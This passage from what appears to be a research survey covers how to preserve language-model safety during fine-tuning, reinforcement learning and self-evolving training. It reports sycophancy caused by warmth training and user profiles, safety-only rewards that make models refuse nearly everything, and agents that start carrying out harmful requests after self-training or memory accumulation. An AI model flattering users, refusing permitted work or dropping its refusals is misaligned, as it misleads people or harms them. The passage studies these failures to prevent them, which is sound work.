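|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| Same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

On-policy distillation, the last step in the table, makes the fine-tuned model write responses and uses the original model to grade every token. Training lowers

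$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where π_θ is the model in training and π₀ the original. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a certain opening word a probability of 0.6 and the original gave it 0.05. Whenever the fine-tuned model writes that word, it contributes log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, to the loss. If the two models agree, the contribution is zero.

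Replaying a model's own answers doesn't do the same thing, even though the average gradient is zero at the start. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B only on its own answers, every practical learning rate made it worse at following instructions, probably because small batches are uneven. If a model begins half its answers with "Sure", a batch of 16 may contain ten such answers by chance, and training on that batch makes the word more likely. The model then drifts from the version that wrote the data. Distillation avoids this because it compares the two models' probabilities and makes no correction while they match.

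The experiment measured neither refusals nor honesty. The obvious extension is to distill from the original model on harmful requests, and on harmless requests that resemble them, after each update to the documents. As with DER, this would also restore the original model's unsafe answers and needless refusals.

### Learning a user's style

Training on a friendly style can make a model too agreeable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on warm answers raised sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by 11 percentage points and made the answers less accurate. In its own experiments, a model trained for general warmth complied with harmful requests in a friendly tone, while a model trained on less agreeable personas stayed warm but refused. The method selects persona data and doesn't use replay, so the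 paper doesn't show whether a few safety examples would have protected the warmer model.

A model can also become more agreeable without any training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The effect may depend on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that personal details made models more likely to challenge users when the model was giving advice, but less likely to hold their position when the model was acting as a social peer.

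These results suggest a kind of replay example that ordinary safety sets lack. The prompt would include a profile of the user and one of the user's opinions, and the response would politely disagree if the facts contradict that opinion. Some examples should have the model agree with a user who is right, because otherwise it might learn to contradict people whenever it sees a profile.

### Safety prompts with their own reward

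In reinforcement learning, a safety example has a prompt and a rule for grading responses, but no fixed answer to imitate. The model writes several responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Many current methods compare responses to the same prompt. If the model writes eight responses to a harmful request and all are equally good refusals, they get the same reward and the prompt doesn't change the model. If one of the eight complies, its lower reward makes the model less likely to comply in future. Safety prompts therefore have little effect until the model starts to comply with some harmful requests.

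The grading rule has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained reasoning models with the reward

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_f\cdot\begin{cases}r_s & \text{for harmful prompts}\\ r_n & \text{for harmless prompts}\end{cases}$$

where r_f checks the format of the reasoning, r_s rewards safety and r_n rewards completing the task. Separate rewards gave a better balance between safety and refusal than a single preference score for every prompt. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals while maintaining safety.

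A model rewarded only for safety can learn to refuse everything, because a refusal is always safe. If half the prompts are harmless and refusing those earns nothing, refusing everything earns only about half the available reward. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), training Qwen3-4B on a safety-only reward produced near-perfect safety and an extremely high refusal rate. A mixed reward that penalized excessive refusal raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97 without such a high refusal rate. Math and coding scores hardly changed even with the safety-only reward, so those tests would not have revealed the over-refusal.

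Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks may need less protection than supervised fine-tuning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that training with automatically checkable answers can improve reasoning without weakening safety. This is consistent with Chen, Razin and colleagues, who had earlier found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In a test by Kaczér and colleagues, a small model still learned math when good examples were interleaved, which suggests that adding protection interferes little with learning.

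### Models that create their own training data

Results for self-improving systems are less reassuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then learns by solving them. They tested two Qwen2.5 models every ten steps for 200 steps, and safety declined gradually although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. These were base and coding models, so the result doesn't show how much safety a carefully aligned chat model would lose. But a separate agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions before self-training and carried them out afterward.

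A short round of safety training afterward raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. This repair worked less well than those that needed ten examples or fewer. One possible reason is that the base model had no strong tendency to refuse that the training could restore.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that mixing in safety data protects such systems only briefly, because the method assumes a single round of training on a fixed dataset. If the source of the bad behavior remains, later rounds will recreate it. This is a good argument against adding safety data only once, but it neither tests nor rules out including safety prompts in every round, which would keep correcting the model. Short tests also don't establish what happens later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving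 Agents* (2026) found persistent losses from harmless experience over as many as 800 steps, but a deployed agent could keep learning indefinitely.

Replay also can't protect an agent whose behavior changes without training. When Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store strategies from its past work in memory, its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, though its weights stayed the same. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references, not rules, raised the rate to 66.9%. Developers of such agents need to test the memory and the model together.

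### What developers disclose

Some developers now describe how they keep safety data in the mixture while training other skills, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually specific. Safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the data during reinforcement learning for an alignment and safety "teacher" model. These tasks covered single-turn and multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and tool use, with harmful, harmless and borderline requests. Even so, the model tended to get better at refusing harmful requests and worse at helping with harmless ones. A later distillation stage reversed both trends. The 5% weight is not directly comparable to a 5% mixing ratio in supervised fine-tuning, because in reinforcement learning the rewards also affect how strongly each task changes the model.

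Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) instead describes training one specialist model for science and math, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combining their abilities in a single model. The company calls balancing safety and helpfulness a key technical challenge.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains how to build preference data that covers both harmful responses and needless refusals. For harmful prompts, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful, while for harmless prompts, the preferred response is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. A reward model trained on these pairs can grade new responses during reinforcement learning.

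These accounts describe developers' own training, where they control all the data. They may not apply to customer fine-tuning, for which the best evidence is indirect. Zhang, He and colleagues broke GPT-4.1's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so whatever safeguards the service applied did not prevent this.

### Replaying values and character

A replay set could also include examples of the character a developer wants the model to have, such as kindly telling a user that a business plan has a serious flaw, or admitting a mistake the user hasn't noticed. Refusal examples don't teach either habit, and context confusion shows that generic safety examples can fail to preserve a model's judgment.

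There is very little evidence on whether this works. In the closest test, Tagade and colleagues mixed a model's descriptions of itself into data that causes emergent misalignment. The descriptions reduced misalignment, but the test didn't cover a series of ordinary updates, and a model can describe itself well and still flatter people. A useful experiment would fine-tune one model on several harmless tasks in turn, with refusals, character dialogues or both in the replay set, and measure honesty and flattery after each round. The tests should use new situations, since a model could learn to repeat the right sentiments without acting on them.
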